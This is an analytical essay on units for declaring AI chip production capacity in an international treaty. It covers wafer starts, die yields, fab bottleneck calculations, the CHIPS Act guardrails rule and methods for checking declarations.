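# Units for declaring AI chip production capacity in a treaty

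## What a production declaration states and how an AI chip is made

A production declaration is a formal statement in which a state tells its treaty partners how much of a controlled item it makes or could make. Arms control has relied on declarations for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, states report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and international inspectors regularly check those reports, largely by taking measurements on site. A treaty on artificial intelligence could include similar declarations for AI chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI systems.

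Such a treaty would have to specify the unit in which states declare their production capacity. Negotiators have five plausible options: wafer starts per month (the number of silicon discs a factory begins to process each month), good dies (the working pieces of silicon on those discs), stacks of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor), packaged accelerators (the finished chips), and the total FLOP/s of those chips (the number of arithmetic operations they can perform per second).

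No AI treaty with production declarations is in force, and none looks close. In September, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown of AI development, and that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might not be achievable. At the end of November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was still exploring what the two countries could verify together. So far there is only a small literature of drafts and proposals.

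### A draft agreement without a unit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete example treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The treaty caps the computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. The cap would achieve little unless the parties knew where the chips were, so Article V requires each state to register its existing clusters of AI chips, and Article VI covers newly made chips.

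The argument for monitoring AI chip factories is that there are few of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they think tracking chips from manufacture onward is more reliable than searching for secret data centres afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, the parties need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

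A declaration gives inspectors a total, which tracking alone does not provide. If a state declares that its plants made 100,000 accelerators in a year and inspectors can trace 97,000 of them to registered data centres, somebody has to account for the other 3,000. Without the declared figure, the inspectors would have no particular reason to think their list of 97,000 chips was incomplete.

Article VI partly does this. It places production under a technical body that the parties run jointly. Monitoring covers fabrication, high-bandwidth memory production, testing, packaging and assembly. If the technical body cannot track a plant's chips, the plant must stop making them. Paragraph 7 also allows the treaty's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, to limit "total annual production of AI chips". But the draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definitions of an AI chip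 and a production facility to an annex that nobody has written yet.

It also gives no unit for the limit. Read literally, paragraph 7 limits the number of chips. But Article II defines a measure of computing performance, the H100-equivalent (the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip), which Scher and colleagues call their primary metric for computing capacity. They apply it to clusters in data centres and do not say whether it also applies to production, so a lawyer could argue that the limit is measured in either chips or H100-equivalents.

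Other proposals have the same gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry to which fabs and chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales, without fixing what a volume is a volume of. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include some tracking of chip production but only two include production caps, one of them the Scher draft. Three provide for inspections of chip fabs, and by their classification neither of the two with caps is among them. (That may be a little hard on Article VI, which does require monitoring of the plants and merely postpones the question of how.)

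### Capacity, output and stock

A state could declare three quantities, which the drafts tend not to distinguish. Capacity is what a plant could make in a period, output is what it did make, and stock is what exists on a given date, regardless of who made it or when. A fab that can start 10,000 wafers a month but starts only 6,000 has a capacity of 10,000 wafer starts a month, and its output is what it makes from the 6,000.

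The Chemical Weapons Convention already distinguishes the first two. It defines production capacity as the "annual quantitative potential for manufacturing" a specific chemical. The rules of the OPCW, which administers the convention, require a state that declares a former weapons plant to report the weight in tonnes of the chemicals made there and, as a separate item, the plant's capacity. Civilian industry is covered by a yearly declaration of past activity. British guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), requires one from any site that produced, processed or consumed more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne of a listed chemical, depending on the chemical.

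Paragraph 7 of the Scher draft is meant to address excess production capacity, which would let a party leave the agreement and build up computing power before the others could react. However, it sets a limit on annual production, which is output rather than capacity. A state could run a fab at half speed, stay under the limit every year, and double its production within months of withdrawing.

Article VI does not require a state to declare how much its plants could make, though some of its other provisions affect capacity. Transfers of chipmaking equipment between parties need the consensus of the Executive Council, whereas sales of chips between them have a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many.

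The draft treats stock far more carefully. Within 120 days each party must submit a register of its chip clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Output and stock declarations can then check each other, because for each type of chip

stock at year's end = stock at year's start + output + imports − exports − chips destroyed.

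The equation only balances if both declarations use the same unit. If the register lists finished chips and the production figure is in wafers, someone must convert one into the other, and the conversion depends on what happens along the production line.

### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Production begins with a blank wafer, a round silicon disc that is 300 mm across in advanced plants. A plant that processes wafers is called a fab, and it records a wafer start when a wafer enters the production line. Nvidia designs the large majority of AI chips but owns no fab for them. It buys their production from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips.

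The wafer then goes through thousands of processing steps over several weeks, according to Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages*. Lithography, which prints the circuit patterns with light, is repeated many times. IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* gives 80 or more passes for a modern advanced logic wafer. Because processing takes weeks, a wafer that enters the fab in December becomes chips in the following year. A state making annual declarations could report it under either year, or under neither, unless the treaty specifies which date counts.

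The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles, called dies, which are tested before the wafer is cut. *Semiconductor Testing Process*, a guide from the testing company Infinita Lab, describes how a probe card makes temporary contact with each die to separate working dies from faulty ones, which saves the cost of packaging the faulty ones. At this point the fab, or a contractor that tests for it, can count the good dies.

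However, which dies count as "good" is partly a commercial decision. According to *Semiconductor device fabrication*, makers grade dies by properties such as speed and the number of working cores, and sell some imperfect ones as lower-tier products. The number of good dies per wafer therefore depends on where the designer sets the limits. A wafer map records each die's position and grade, and the packaging plant can also use it. TechTarget lists the steps after the test as dicing (sawing the wafer into separate dies), assembly and final test.

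High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several memory dies bonded on top of one another. A memory maker fabricates those dies on its own wafers in its own plants. Koopmanschap and Barten name three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The research organisation Epoch AI, in a 2026 analysis of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, describes a fourth, China's CXMT, whose HBM output was very small at the start of 2026 and has been growing since. The records of how many HBM stacks are made therefore belong to companies that neither design AI chips nor make their processors.

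Chipmakers can also store HBM stacks and use them in a later year's accelerators. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM in 2024 and 2025 and is still using the last of it in 2026. Some AI chips use no HBM. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 are a model that probably uses a slower kind of memory.

The packaging plant combines the two streams by mounting logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries data between them. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The dominant packaging process is TSMC's CoWoS. TSMC quotes CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, which can be confusing because those wafers hold interposers, not processors. After a final test, the plant ships the packaged accelerator to the designer or the designer's customer. This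 accelerator is what most people mean by "an AI chip", although, as Epoch AI points out, engineers also use "chip" loosely for a bare die.

A production figure in FLOP/s is calculated, rather than counted on the production line, by multiplying the number of accelerators of each model by that model's rated speed and adding up the results for all models. The designer provides the rated speed.

| Unit | Where the count takes place | Who holds the record |
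|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | Entry of blank wafers into the logic fab | The fab |
| Good dies | Wafer test, before cutting | The fab or its test contractor, often the designer as well |
| HBM stacks | Test of the finished stack | The memory maker |
| Packaged accelerators | Final test after packaging | The packaging plant and the chip designer |
| Total FLOP/s | Nowhere on the line; a calculation from accelerator counts | The chip designer, for the rated speed |

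### Yield

Some output fails at every stage, and yield is the share that survives. Line yield is the share of wafers that survive, die yield is the share of working dies on those wafers, and packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. An example with invented round numbers shows how the three combine.

A fab starts 1,000 wafers. Line yield is 95 percent, so 950 wafers finish processing. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, for a total of 57,000, and a die yield of 80 percent leaves 45,600 good ones. Each accelerator uses two dies, so there are enough for 22,800 packages. With a packaging yield of 95 percent, 21,660 accelerators work. Perfect yields would have given 30,000.

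If die yield falls to 60 percent and nothing else changes, the same 1,000 wafer starts produce 16,245 accelerators, a quarter fewer. A truthful declaration in wafer starts would be the same in both cases.

When a package fails, the good parts inside it are lost too. In the first case 1,140 packages fail. If each holds two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, 2,280 good dies and 9,120 good stacks are scrapped. An inspector who compares the memory maker's deliveries with the number of finished accelerators will find those stacks missing, and only the packaging plant's records can show whether they were really scrapped.

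Yields vary by plant and by design. Larger dies generally have lower yields because each die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei, as it came to depend on a less mature Chinese fab, went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 flagship chip to two of about 400 mm² in the successor.

### What makes a unit good

A unit is useful to a treaty if it meets two separate requirements. It must closely track AI computing power, since that is what the parties want to restrain, and an outsider must be able to check the declared figure.

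A plain count of chips can hide large differences in their performance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, a ratio of about one to 26. A yearly limit of one million chips would therefore allow roughly 590,000 H100-equivalents for a maker of chips like Huawei's and about 3.9 million for a maker of chips like Nvidia's. Two governments seem unlikely to accept that as an equal limit once their engineers have examined it. The H100-equivalent is itself a theoretical figure, as Epoch AI says, and leaves out memory and software, which also affect how much work a chip does.

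The second demand depends on what an inspector can see and whose records the inspector can read. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines could put an upper limit on the number of chips it can make. Neither measure shows how much of its capacity the fab used, or how many of its wafers carried phone processors instead of AI chips. Determining output requires checking records, for example through the inventory audits that Scher and Thiergart propose, or by comparing fab logs with customs and purchase records, as in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

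Chipmakers have commercial reasons to keep such paperwork private, especially yield figures. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing to work around the industry's secrecy. The paper is about detecting tampering with chips rather than counting them, but an inspector who wanted to count them would face much the same secrecy.

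The two demands can conflict. A wafer start is a physical event that a camera at the right door could record, but converting wafer starts to computing power requires knowing the die size, the yields and the design of the chip. Total FLOP/s is computing power by definition, but it can't be observed on camera.

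## Wafer starts per month

The chip industry usually measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) put TSMC's capacity at 3 nm, one of its newest manufacturing processes, at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. A treaty could adopt this unit without much change to how fabs keep records, but it would need a tighter definition than the trade press uses, because the phrase covers several quantities.

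Unless a treaty specifies how to count wafers, a government could truthfully declare any of four monthly figures for the same fab. Suppose the fab has the equipment to start 40,000 wafers a month, all 300 mm across, but starts only 32,000 because orders are slack. If 5% of those fail during production, it finishes 30,400. The fourth figure comes from converting capacity into 200 mm equivalents, as some industry totals do. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so the capacity of 40,000 becomes 90,000.

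Because processing takes weeks, a growing fab also starts more wafers in a month than it finishes, even if it loses none.

Published figures seldom make clear whether they describe output or capacity. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* (June 2026) put TSMC's 3 nm production at around 150,000 wafers a month, below the bottom of TechNode's range. The figures may differ because one is output and the other capacity, or because the two outlets had different sources in the supply chain.

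Production can exceed even installed capacity. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expect TSMC to run its 3 nm lines at more than 100 percent of their nameplate capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC is also moving some processing steps to other fabs to make room. A wafer may then start in one fab and undergo some of its processing in another, so the treaty should specify that each wafer counts once, at the fab where it started.

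### What sets a fab's capacity

A wafer returns to the same kinds of machine repeatedly, for lithography and for other steps. Engineers sort the machines into tool groups by the job they do, and the group with the heaviest load limits the output of the whole fab. INFICON, an instrument and software company, defines this bottleneck as the group with the highest loading "for a given product mix". The qualification matters for a treaty because the bottleneck can change when the product mix does.

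The capacity of a fab is the smallest value, over all its tool groups, of

tools × wafers per hour × available hours ÷ passes per wafer.

"Available hours" are the hours in the month when a machine is in working order, and "passes" are the number of times each wafer goes through that group of machines.

An illustrative fab has 10 scanners (lithography machines). Each handles 150 wafers an hour and is available for 70 percent of the 730 hours in a month, so together they can perform 10 × 150 × 0.7 × 730 = 766,500 passes a month. If each wafer needs 20 passes, the scanners can handle about 38,300 wafers a month. If a different chip needs 25 passes per wafer, the fab's capacity falls by a fifth, to about 30,700 wafers a month, with the same building and machines.

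The number of passes varies even within one family of processes. Chiam and colleagues describe how TSMC replaced the first version of its 3 nm process with a relaxed one that has far fewer layers made with extreme ultraviolet light, the most expensive kind of lithography. A fab with the same number of extreme ultraviolet scanners could therefore process more wafers after the change, unless other machines limited its output.

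Counting only scanners overstates a fab's capacity when another type of machine limits output. Suppose the same fab has 50 etching machines, which remove material from the wafer. Each handles 30 wafers an hour and is available 80 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 25 etching passes. The scanners could process 38,300 wafers a month for the 20-pass chip, but the etchers limit the fab to 35,040. If the owner bought five more etchers, capacity would rise by 9 percent, up to the scanners' limit, and an inspector who monitored only the scanners would miss the increase.

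Fabs routinely run this calculation. FabTime (2004), a newsletter from a company that sells software to fab managers, describes how to do it using data from the manufacturing execution system, the database that tracks every batch of wafers through the plant. The planner takes the last 8 to 12 weeks of records, works out how long each group of tools was either processing wafers or standing ready, and subtracts time spent redoing faulty steps to get the available hours. The planner then calculates the required hours from the planned output, the expected losses and the sequence of steps for each product, and divides required hours by available hours. Any tool group above 100 percent is a likely bottleneck.

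This method is useful for arms control because it counts standby time as available, so it can show the capacity of a fab that has been running well below it. If the scanners in the example had worked for 35 percent of the month and stood ready for another 35 percent, their calculated capacity would still be about 38,300 wafers. But the result depends on an accurate status log. An operator who recorded the standby time as breakdowns would cut the calculated capacity to about 19,200.

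Planners also leave some slack on purpose. In a conference paper on fab planning, Seidel, Lee and colleagues flag a bottleneck when a tool group's expected use exceeds its expected uptime minus a reserve. *The Illusion of Capacity in Central Planning*, a set of slides by Fordyce, Milne and Singh, explains that when wafers arrive unevenly, keeping every machine busy makes wafers wait longer, so managers trade the number of wafer starts against the time each wafer takes. A state could in good faith declare a capacity that includes this slack, then later exceed it by accepting longer queues. A declaration therefore needs to state the product mix and reserve it assumes. Otherwise, two fabs with identical equipment could honestly report quite different numbers.

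### A legal precedent in the CHIPS Act

American law already contains a limit on chipmaking capacity stated in wafer starts. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor plants in the United States. For ten years, a company that accepts the money may not take part in any significant transaction that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in a "foreign country of concern", a category that includes China, though there are exceptions for older kinds of chip. To enforce this, the Department of Commerce defined capacity and expansion in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), usually known as the guardrails rule.

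The rule gives each kind of plant its own unit, none of which measures computing power. Fabs report wafer starts per year, packaging plants report packages per year, and plants that make blank wafers report wafers per year. Fabs that bond whole wafers together report stacked wafers per year. The department added this last unit after companies pointed out that such fabs produce far fewer stacks than the number of wafers they start.

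The draft of March 2023 used wafer starts and packages per month. Several commenters objected. *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade body, argued that a monthly figure would pick up seasonal and other normal fluctuations, and that an average over the year would be more accurate. The department agreed and changed the period to a year to avoid "undue focus on a single month".

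That seems right for a subsidy rule. The same rule would serve an AI treaty less well, because the parties would also want to know how fast a fab could produce chips if the agreement broke down tomorrow. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company finished 244,000 3 nm wafers in the first quarter of 2025 and 400,000 in the fourth. The average for the year was about 107,000 wafers a month, a fifth below the fourth-quarter rate of 133,000, so it understated what TSMC could make by then. A treaty could ask for both the yearly total and the capacity on the last day of the year.

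Commenters also found that the draft described an existing facility as one operating at the capacity "for which it was designed", but then defined it by its capacity on the day the company signed its agreement with the government. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these very different measurements. It explained that most plants do not always run at their full designed capacity because demand changes, new lines take time to ramp up, and some machines are on order but not yet installed. If a company signed during a slump, a return to normal production could count as an expansion.

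The association wanted the design figure as the baseline, but the Department of Commerce decided to write a specific number into each company's agreement, based on its own assessment of past capacity measurements. If a plant is still being built or modernised when the company signs, the Secretary of Commerce may accept the planned capacity or any lower figure. Baselines are therefore negotiated plant by plant. Two states with a few dozen advanced fabs between them could do the same, although each would have good reason to argue for a high baseline of its own.

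### Why the rule counts rooms as well as wafers

The most useful part of the precedent is probably the definition of "material expansion". In the draft, this meant any addition of space or equipment that raised capacity by more than 5 percent. Companies replied that they regularly upgrade machines and software inside existing plants, and that new machines usually process wafers faster than the old ones they replace. A plant could cross the threshold through ordinary maintenance. They proposed to look for new cleanroom space, the filtered halls where a fab keeps its machines, and the Semiconductor Industry Association added that physical expansions are "easier to identify" than capacity measured by output. (Its members also stood to gain, since the change would leave them free to upgrade.)

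The Department of Commerce accepted the argument, reasoning that cleanroom space indicates how much a plant can produce and, unlike wafer starts, does not ordinarily fluctuate or change with routine upgrades. It called the new measure "substantially easier to monitor". Under the final rule, adding a cleanroom, production line or other physical space to an existing plant is a material expansion if it raises the plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. The department refused requests to raise the threshold. Under a separate provision, older plants lose their exemption once added space has increased their capacity by 10 percent.

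A new cleanroom is easy to see, and wafer starts per year measure whether it adds significant capacity. But the rule can miss growth within an existing cleanroom. The five extra etchers in the earlier example raised capacity by 9 percent, yet they would not count as a material expansion under the rule's text if they fitted into the existing cleanroom without forming a new production line. Elsewhere in the same document, the department says upgrades are permitted if overall capacity does not increase, which is hard to reconcile with the definition it adopted. An AI treaty would have to monitor equipment as well to close this gap.

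The first version of the rule had a much larger loophole. It defined material expansion as growth of an existing facility, so a reader could conclude that a company was free to build a new fab in China. In December 2023 the Department of Commerce revised the definition to include "any construction of a new facility", with no minimum size. The department had always meant to cover new fabs, and most commenters had understood that, but parties to a treaty do not always interpret an unclear definition as the other side intended.

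The rule's ban was still in place on 5 June 2026, according to *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of federal regulations. In February 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the section on units, *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023), still used wafer starts per year for fabs and packages per year for packaging plants.

The rule has limits as a model for verification. It binds companies that want American subsidies, and the Department of Commerce expected it to affect fewer than ten. A company that plans an expansion must notify the government, state the plant's present and planned capacity, and have its chief executive certify the figures. If it breaks the rule, it may have to repay the whole subsidy. The department expected monitoring to cost little, because the trade press follows investment in fabs closely and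 a new fab requires expensive equipment and takes several years to build. That assumption is fair for a listed company, which has shareholders to inform, but less safe for a government building a fab in secret.

### How few of the wafers become AI chips

Even if a state declared its wafer starts perfectly, its partners would still know little about how many AI chips it made, because advanced fabs also make processors for phones, personal computers and network equipment. Epoch AI has estimated how much of three scarce inputs went to the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in 2025. One of these inputs is logic wafers, counting only those made with TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm process families.

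| Input in 2025 | Share used by the four designers | Share used by Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's advanced logic wafers | about 10% | 7.4% |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity | about 87% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 69.3% |

Apple probably used more wafers from the 3 nm family than all four designers combined. AI chips' exact shares depend on the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11 percent for logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* gives about 12 percent for 2025, and more than 90 percent for both packaging and HBM. These differences are small compared with the gap between the first row and the other two. AI chips used almost all of the CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about one logic wafer in ten.

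A small error in a wafer total can be large relative to the number of wafers used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished about 3.4 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which the four designers used roughly 340,000. A 5 percent error in the total would be about 170,000 wafers, half as many as the four designers used together. The two press figures for TSMC's 3 nm lines in mid-2026 differ by more than 5 percent, even though TSMC is probably the most closely watched chipmaker in the world.

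A fab can also make more AI chips without starting more wafers. TSMC planned to start 437,000 3 nm wafers for smartphones in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated that switching a quarter of them to AI chips could produce about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, if enough memory and packaging were available. (For Rubin this is only six or seven processors per wafer, which is low even for very large dies. The estimate may allow for the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin system.) The switch would not change a declaration of total wafer starts.

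This objection may weaken for a while. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, as all the main AI chips move to that process and phone makers leave for 2 nm. Their count covers only 3 nm, but it is broader than Epoch AI's because it includes the ordinary processors and network chips that accompany AI accelerators. If they are right about 2027, the 3 nm total will be a reasonable guide to AI production, but only until AI chips also move to 2 nm and later processes. If the parties to a treaty agreed to make fewer AI chips, their fabs would use the freed capacity for other products, and AI would again be a small share of the wafers.

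A declaration of wafer starts has to break the total down by process and product, for example "40,000 starts a month at 3 nm, of which 6,000 are for accelerator model A." The total alone gives only an upper limit on the number of AI chips, and in a fab that mostly makes phone processors that limit would be several times too high.

### Checking a wafer count

Inspectors could check a declared number of wafer starts in at least five ways, and the fab's lot-tracking records are the most detailed. A fab moves wafers in lots, batches that usually hold up to 25 wafers, and its manufacturing execution system logs each lot's arrival at every step. The charts in FabTime's newsletter list individual lots and show whether each was in process, in a queue or on hold. An inspector could use such records to add up the starts, see which product each lot was for, and check that every wafer was later finished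 or scrapped, or is still in the building. The weakness is that the fab writes the records itself, though forging them would be laborious because a false lot would need a plausible history at hundreds of machines.

Inspectors could check a fab's declared wafer starts against its suppliers' invoices for blank wafers, since a fab cannot start more wafers than it has bought or had in store. This check sets only a maximum, because fabs also use blank wafers to test and calibrate their machines. If a fab bought 45,000 blanks in a month and declared 40,000 starts, inspectors would have to decide whether 5,000 test wafers was believable. A country that makes its own blanks could also divert some before they were invoiced, so inspectors would want to know the output of the blank wafer plants as well.

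Inspectors can also calculate a maximum by counting machines and applying the capacity formula. Scanners are large, expensive and few, so counting them suits a short visit. But inspectors would also have to count the machines in the other tool groups, or they would miss a bottleneck there, and they would need each machine's actual speed. Fordyce and colleagues point out that the tools in a group differ by design in which steps they handle and how fast they work. A software upgrade can also raise a machine's speed without any visible change.

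Scanner logs come closer to actual production, because they record how many wafers each machine exposed. In the earlier example, the ten scanners performed 766,500 passes in a month. To calculate the number of wafers, the inspector divides this total by the number of passes per wafer, which has to come from the fab. If the true number is 20 and the fab claims 25, it will declare about 30,700 wafers for the month instead of 38,300, without falsifying the scanner logs. The sequence of processing steps would reveal the false claim, but it is among a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets. Repeated exposures of faulty wafers inflate the count, and inspectors would have to subtract them.

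Cleanroom area is the crudest of the five measures and the hardest to falsify, since inspectors can measure it on foot and satellites can photograph the construction of a large extension. It also changes slowly. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC cannot simply add 3 nm wafer starts because it lacks cleanroom space. The company has to build the rooms before it can install the machines, and they do not expect it to catch up with demand for two years. If a floor plan has not changed since the last visit, treaty partners can therefore be more confident that the state has not doubled its capacity.

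Scanner logs and lot records are the only records that could distinguish AI chips from phone chips. The logs could do so only if they identify the mask, the patterned plate for a particular chip design, and the lot records only if the fab labels its products truthfully. A finished wafer is harder to disguise. It holds only about 60 AI processors if their dies are near the largest size a scanner can print, but several hundred phone processors. An inspector could see the difference by opening randomly chosen boxes at the end of the line, without learning anything about how the fab made the wafers.

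## Good dies

Declaring good dies would solve two of the problems with wafer starts. The count leaves out silicon that failed the wafer test, and because every die belongs to a particular chip design, a state can report its AI dies separately from its phone processors. The count also rises when a fab reduces its defects, because the same wafers then produce more good dies.

The number of good dies on a wafer depends on the size of the die, the number of defects, and the maker's standard for "good". An inspector can measure a die with a ruler, but the defects and the standard are much harder to establish from outside.

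### How many dies fit on a wafer

Engineers use the term gross dies for all the complete dies on a wafer, working or not. *SIAM* (2021) and Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use the same approximation for the number:

N = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

N is the number of gross dies, d is the diameter of the usable part of the wafer in millimetres, and A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, which would give the number of dies if rectangles could fill a circle. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim by dividing the circumference of the wafer by the diagonal of a square die. The formula ignores the narrow lanes where the saw cuts, so it tends to give a slightly high count.

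Chipmakers also can't use the outermost ring of the wafer. Epoch AI assumes a loss of 3 mm at the edge, which reduces d from 300 mm to 294 mm. Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 mm², close to the limit of about 850 mm² for a single logic die. For a die of that size, the formula gives 83.4 − 22.9 = 60.5, or 60 whole dies. For a 400 mm² die, roughly the size of each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 950, it gives 169.7 − 32.7 = 137.1, or 137 dies. Without the edge loss, the results would be 63 and 143.

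An inspector with access to a finished wafer can count the dies on it. The formula is more useful for checking a declaration remotely, when a teardown of a purchased chip has revealed its die size.

### How many of them work

Defect density, usually written D₀, is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. Multiplying it by the area of a die gives λ, the average number of fatal defects per die. (Units need care here. *SIAM* states defect density per square millimetre and Du and colleagues per square centimetre, so the same fab's figure differs by a factor of 100.)

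The Poisson model assumes that defects fall independently of one another and are equally likely to land anywhere. The share of dies with no defect, which is the die yield Y, is then

Y = e^(−λ), with λ = D₀ × A.

At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8.14 cm² die has λ = 0.814 and a yield of 44 percent, so about 27 of the 60 dies are free of defects. The 4 cm² die has λ = 0.4 and a yield of 67 percent, so about 92 of the 137 dies are free of defects.

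The smaller die also produces more good silicon in total. The 27 large dies have a combined area of about 22,000 mm², and the 92 small ones about 36,800 mm², or 1.7 times as much. This is partly because small dies fit the round edge better, but mostly because a single defect ruins 400 mm² of silicon instead of 814 mm². At twice the defect density, the wafer holds 12 good large dies or 62 good small ones, and the small dies have about 2.5 times the total area. Smaller dies therefore make most sense for a designer that relies on a less mature fab, as Huawei does.

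Engineers have known since the 1960s that the Poisson model is too pessimistic about large chips. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, trace the discovery to a 1964 paper by Murphy and explain the cause: defects tend to cluster. Ten defects on one die ruin one die, whereas ten scattered defects can ruin ten. Murphy allowed λ to vary around its average, following a triangular distribution, and obtained

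Y = ((1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ)².

Later researchers replaced the triangle with a more flexible curve, the gamma distribution. The result is the negative binomial model,

Y = (1 + λ ÷ α)^(−α),

where α is the cluster parameter and λ is again the average. A low α means strong clustering. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of 0.3 to 7 and say that clustering has effectively disappeared once α exceeds 4 or 5. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips that combine several dies, uses this formula and describes it as one of the most widely used.

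The models give the following numbers of good dies for the same wafer, again at 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

| Yield model | 814 mm² die (60 gross) | 400 mm² die (137 gross) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 27 | 92 |
| Murphy | 28 | 93 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 30 | 95 |
| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 33 | 98 |

The choice of model matters less here than the defect density. If the density fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the Poisson count for the large die would rise from 27 to 40. A treaty does not need to choose a model, because the parties would declare the number of dies that passed testing. An inspector could still use the models to judge whether a declared yield is believable for a die of that size.

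### What counts as good

The yield formulas, when applied to the whole area of a die, count only dies with no fatal defects. Chipmakers also sell many dies that have them, because an AI processor consists largely of identical blocks and the maker can switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's published description of the H100 lists 144 such blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, on the full die. The fastest version of the H100 uses 132 of them, and a slower version, sold as a plug-in card, uses 114. A die with up to 12 faulty blocks can therefore be sold as the fastest version if everything else on it works.

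This can change the count a good deal. If the blocks cover half of the 814 mm² die, a defect in that half disables one block, which the maker can spare, so only defects in the other 407 mm² make the die unsellable. The Poisson yield rises to 67 percent, and the wafer that had 27 perfect dies has about 40 that the maker can sell. The maker could honestly report either number as its count of "good dies".

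The maker also sorts dies by speed. Dies that draw too much power at the intended clock speed can go into a slower product. The pass mark is a setting in the test program, so the maker can change it without changing the production line. If demand exceeds supply, the maker might launch a cheaper model with 100 working blocks, and some of the dies it rejected last month would then count as good.

A state that wanted to declare fewer dies could raise the pass mark. If it required all 144 blocks to work, it would declare 27 dies per wafer instead of 40. The 13 rejected dies would be nearly as fast as the rest, and over 10,000 wafers the state would accumulate 130,000 of them without falsifying its records. A treaty could set its own pass mark for each chip design, but designs change often, so the parties would have to keep renegotiating. It would probably be simpler to count every die the maker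 does not destroy, whatever its grade.

### What outsiders know about yields

Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85 percent for logic dies made with advanced processes, with larger dies toward the lower end. For a wafer with 60 gross dies, that range gives 30 to 51 good dies. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers would still be uncertain about the number of good dies by a factor of 1.7. The Poisson result of 44 percent for the H100-sized die falls below the range, perhaps because Epoch AI also counts dies that pass the test with faulty blocks switched off.

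TSMC's recent public statements compare its processes with one another instead of giving yields. According to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2024), the company said that N3E, its second 3 nm process, had about the same defect density as its 5 nm process. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* describes the yield of the next version, N3P, as comparable to N3E's. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported that in April 2025 the company showed its 2 nm process had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than three earlier generations had at the same stage. In July 2026, Shilov's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reported that the following generation was progressing even faster.

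These comparisons are probably sound, because TSMC's customers soon learn the yields of their own chips and would notice an exaggeration. But they only relate one process to another, without giving a defect density for any of them. An outsider who learned the true defect density of the 5 nm process could make a fair guess at those of N3E and N3P. Without that figure, the comparisons show only that yields have held up from one generation to the next.

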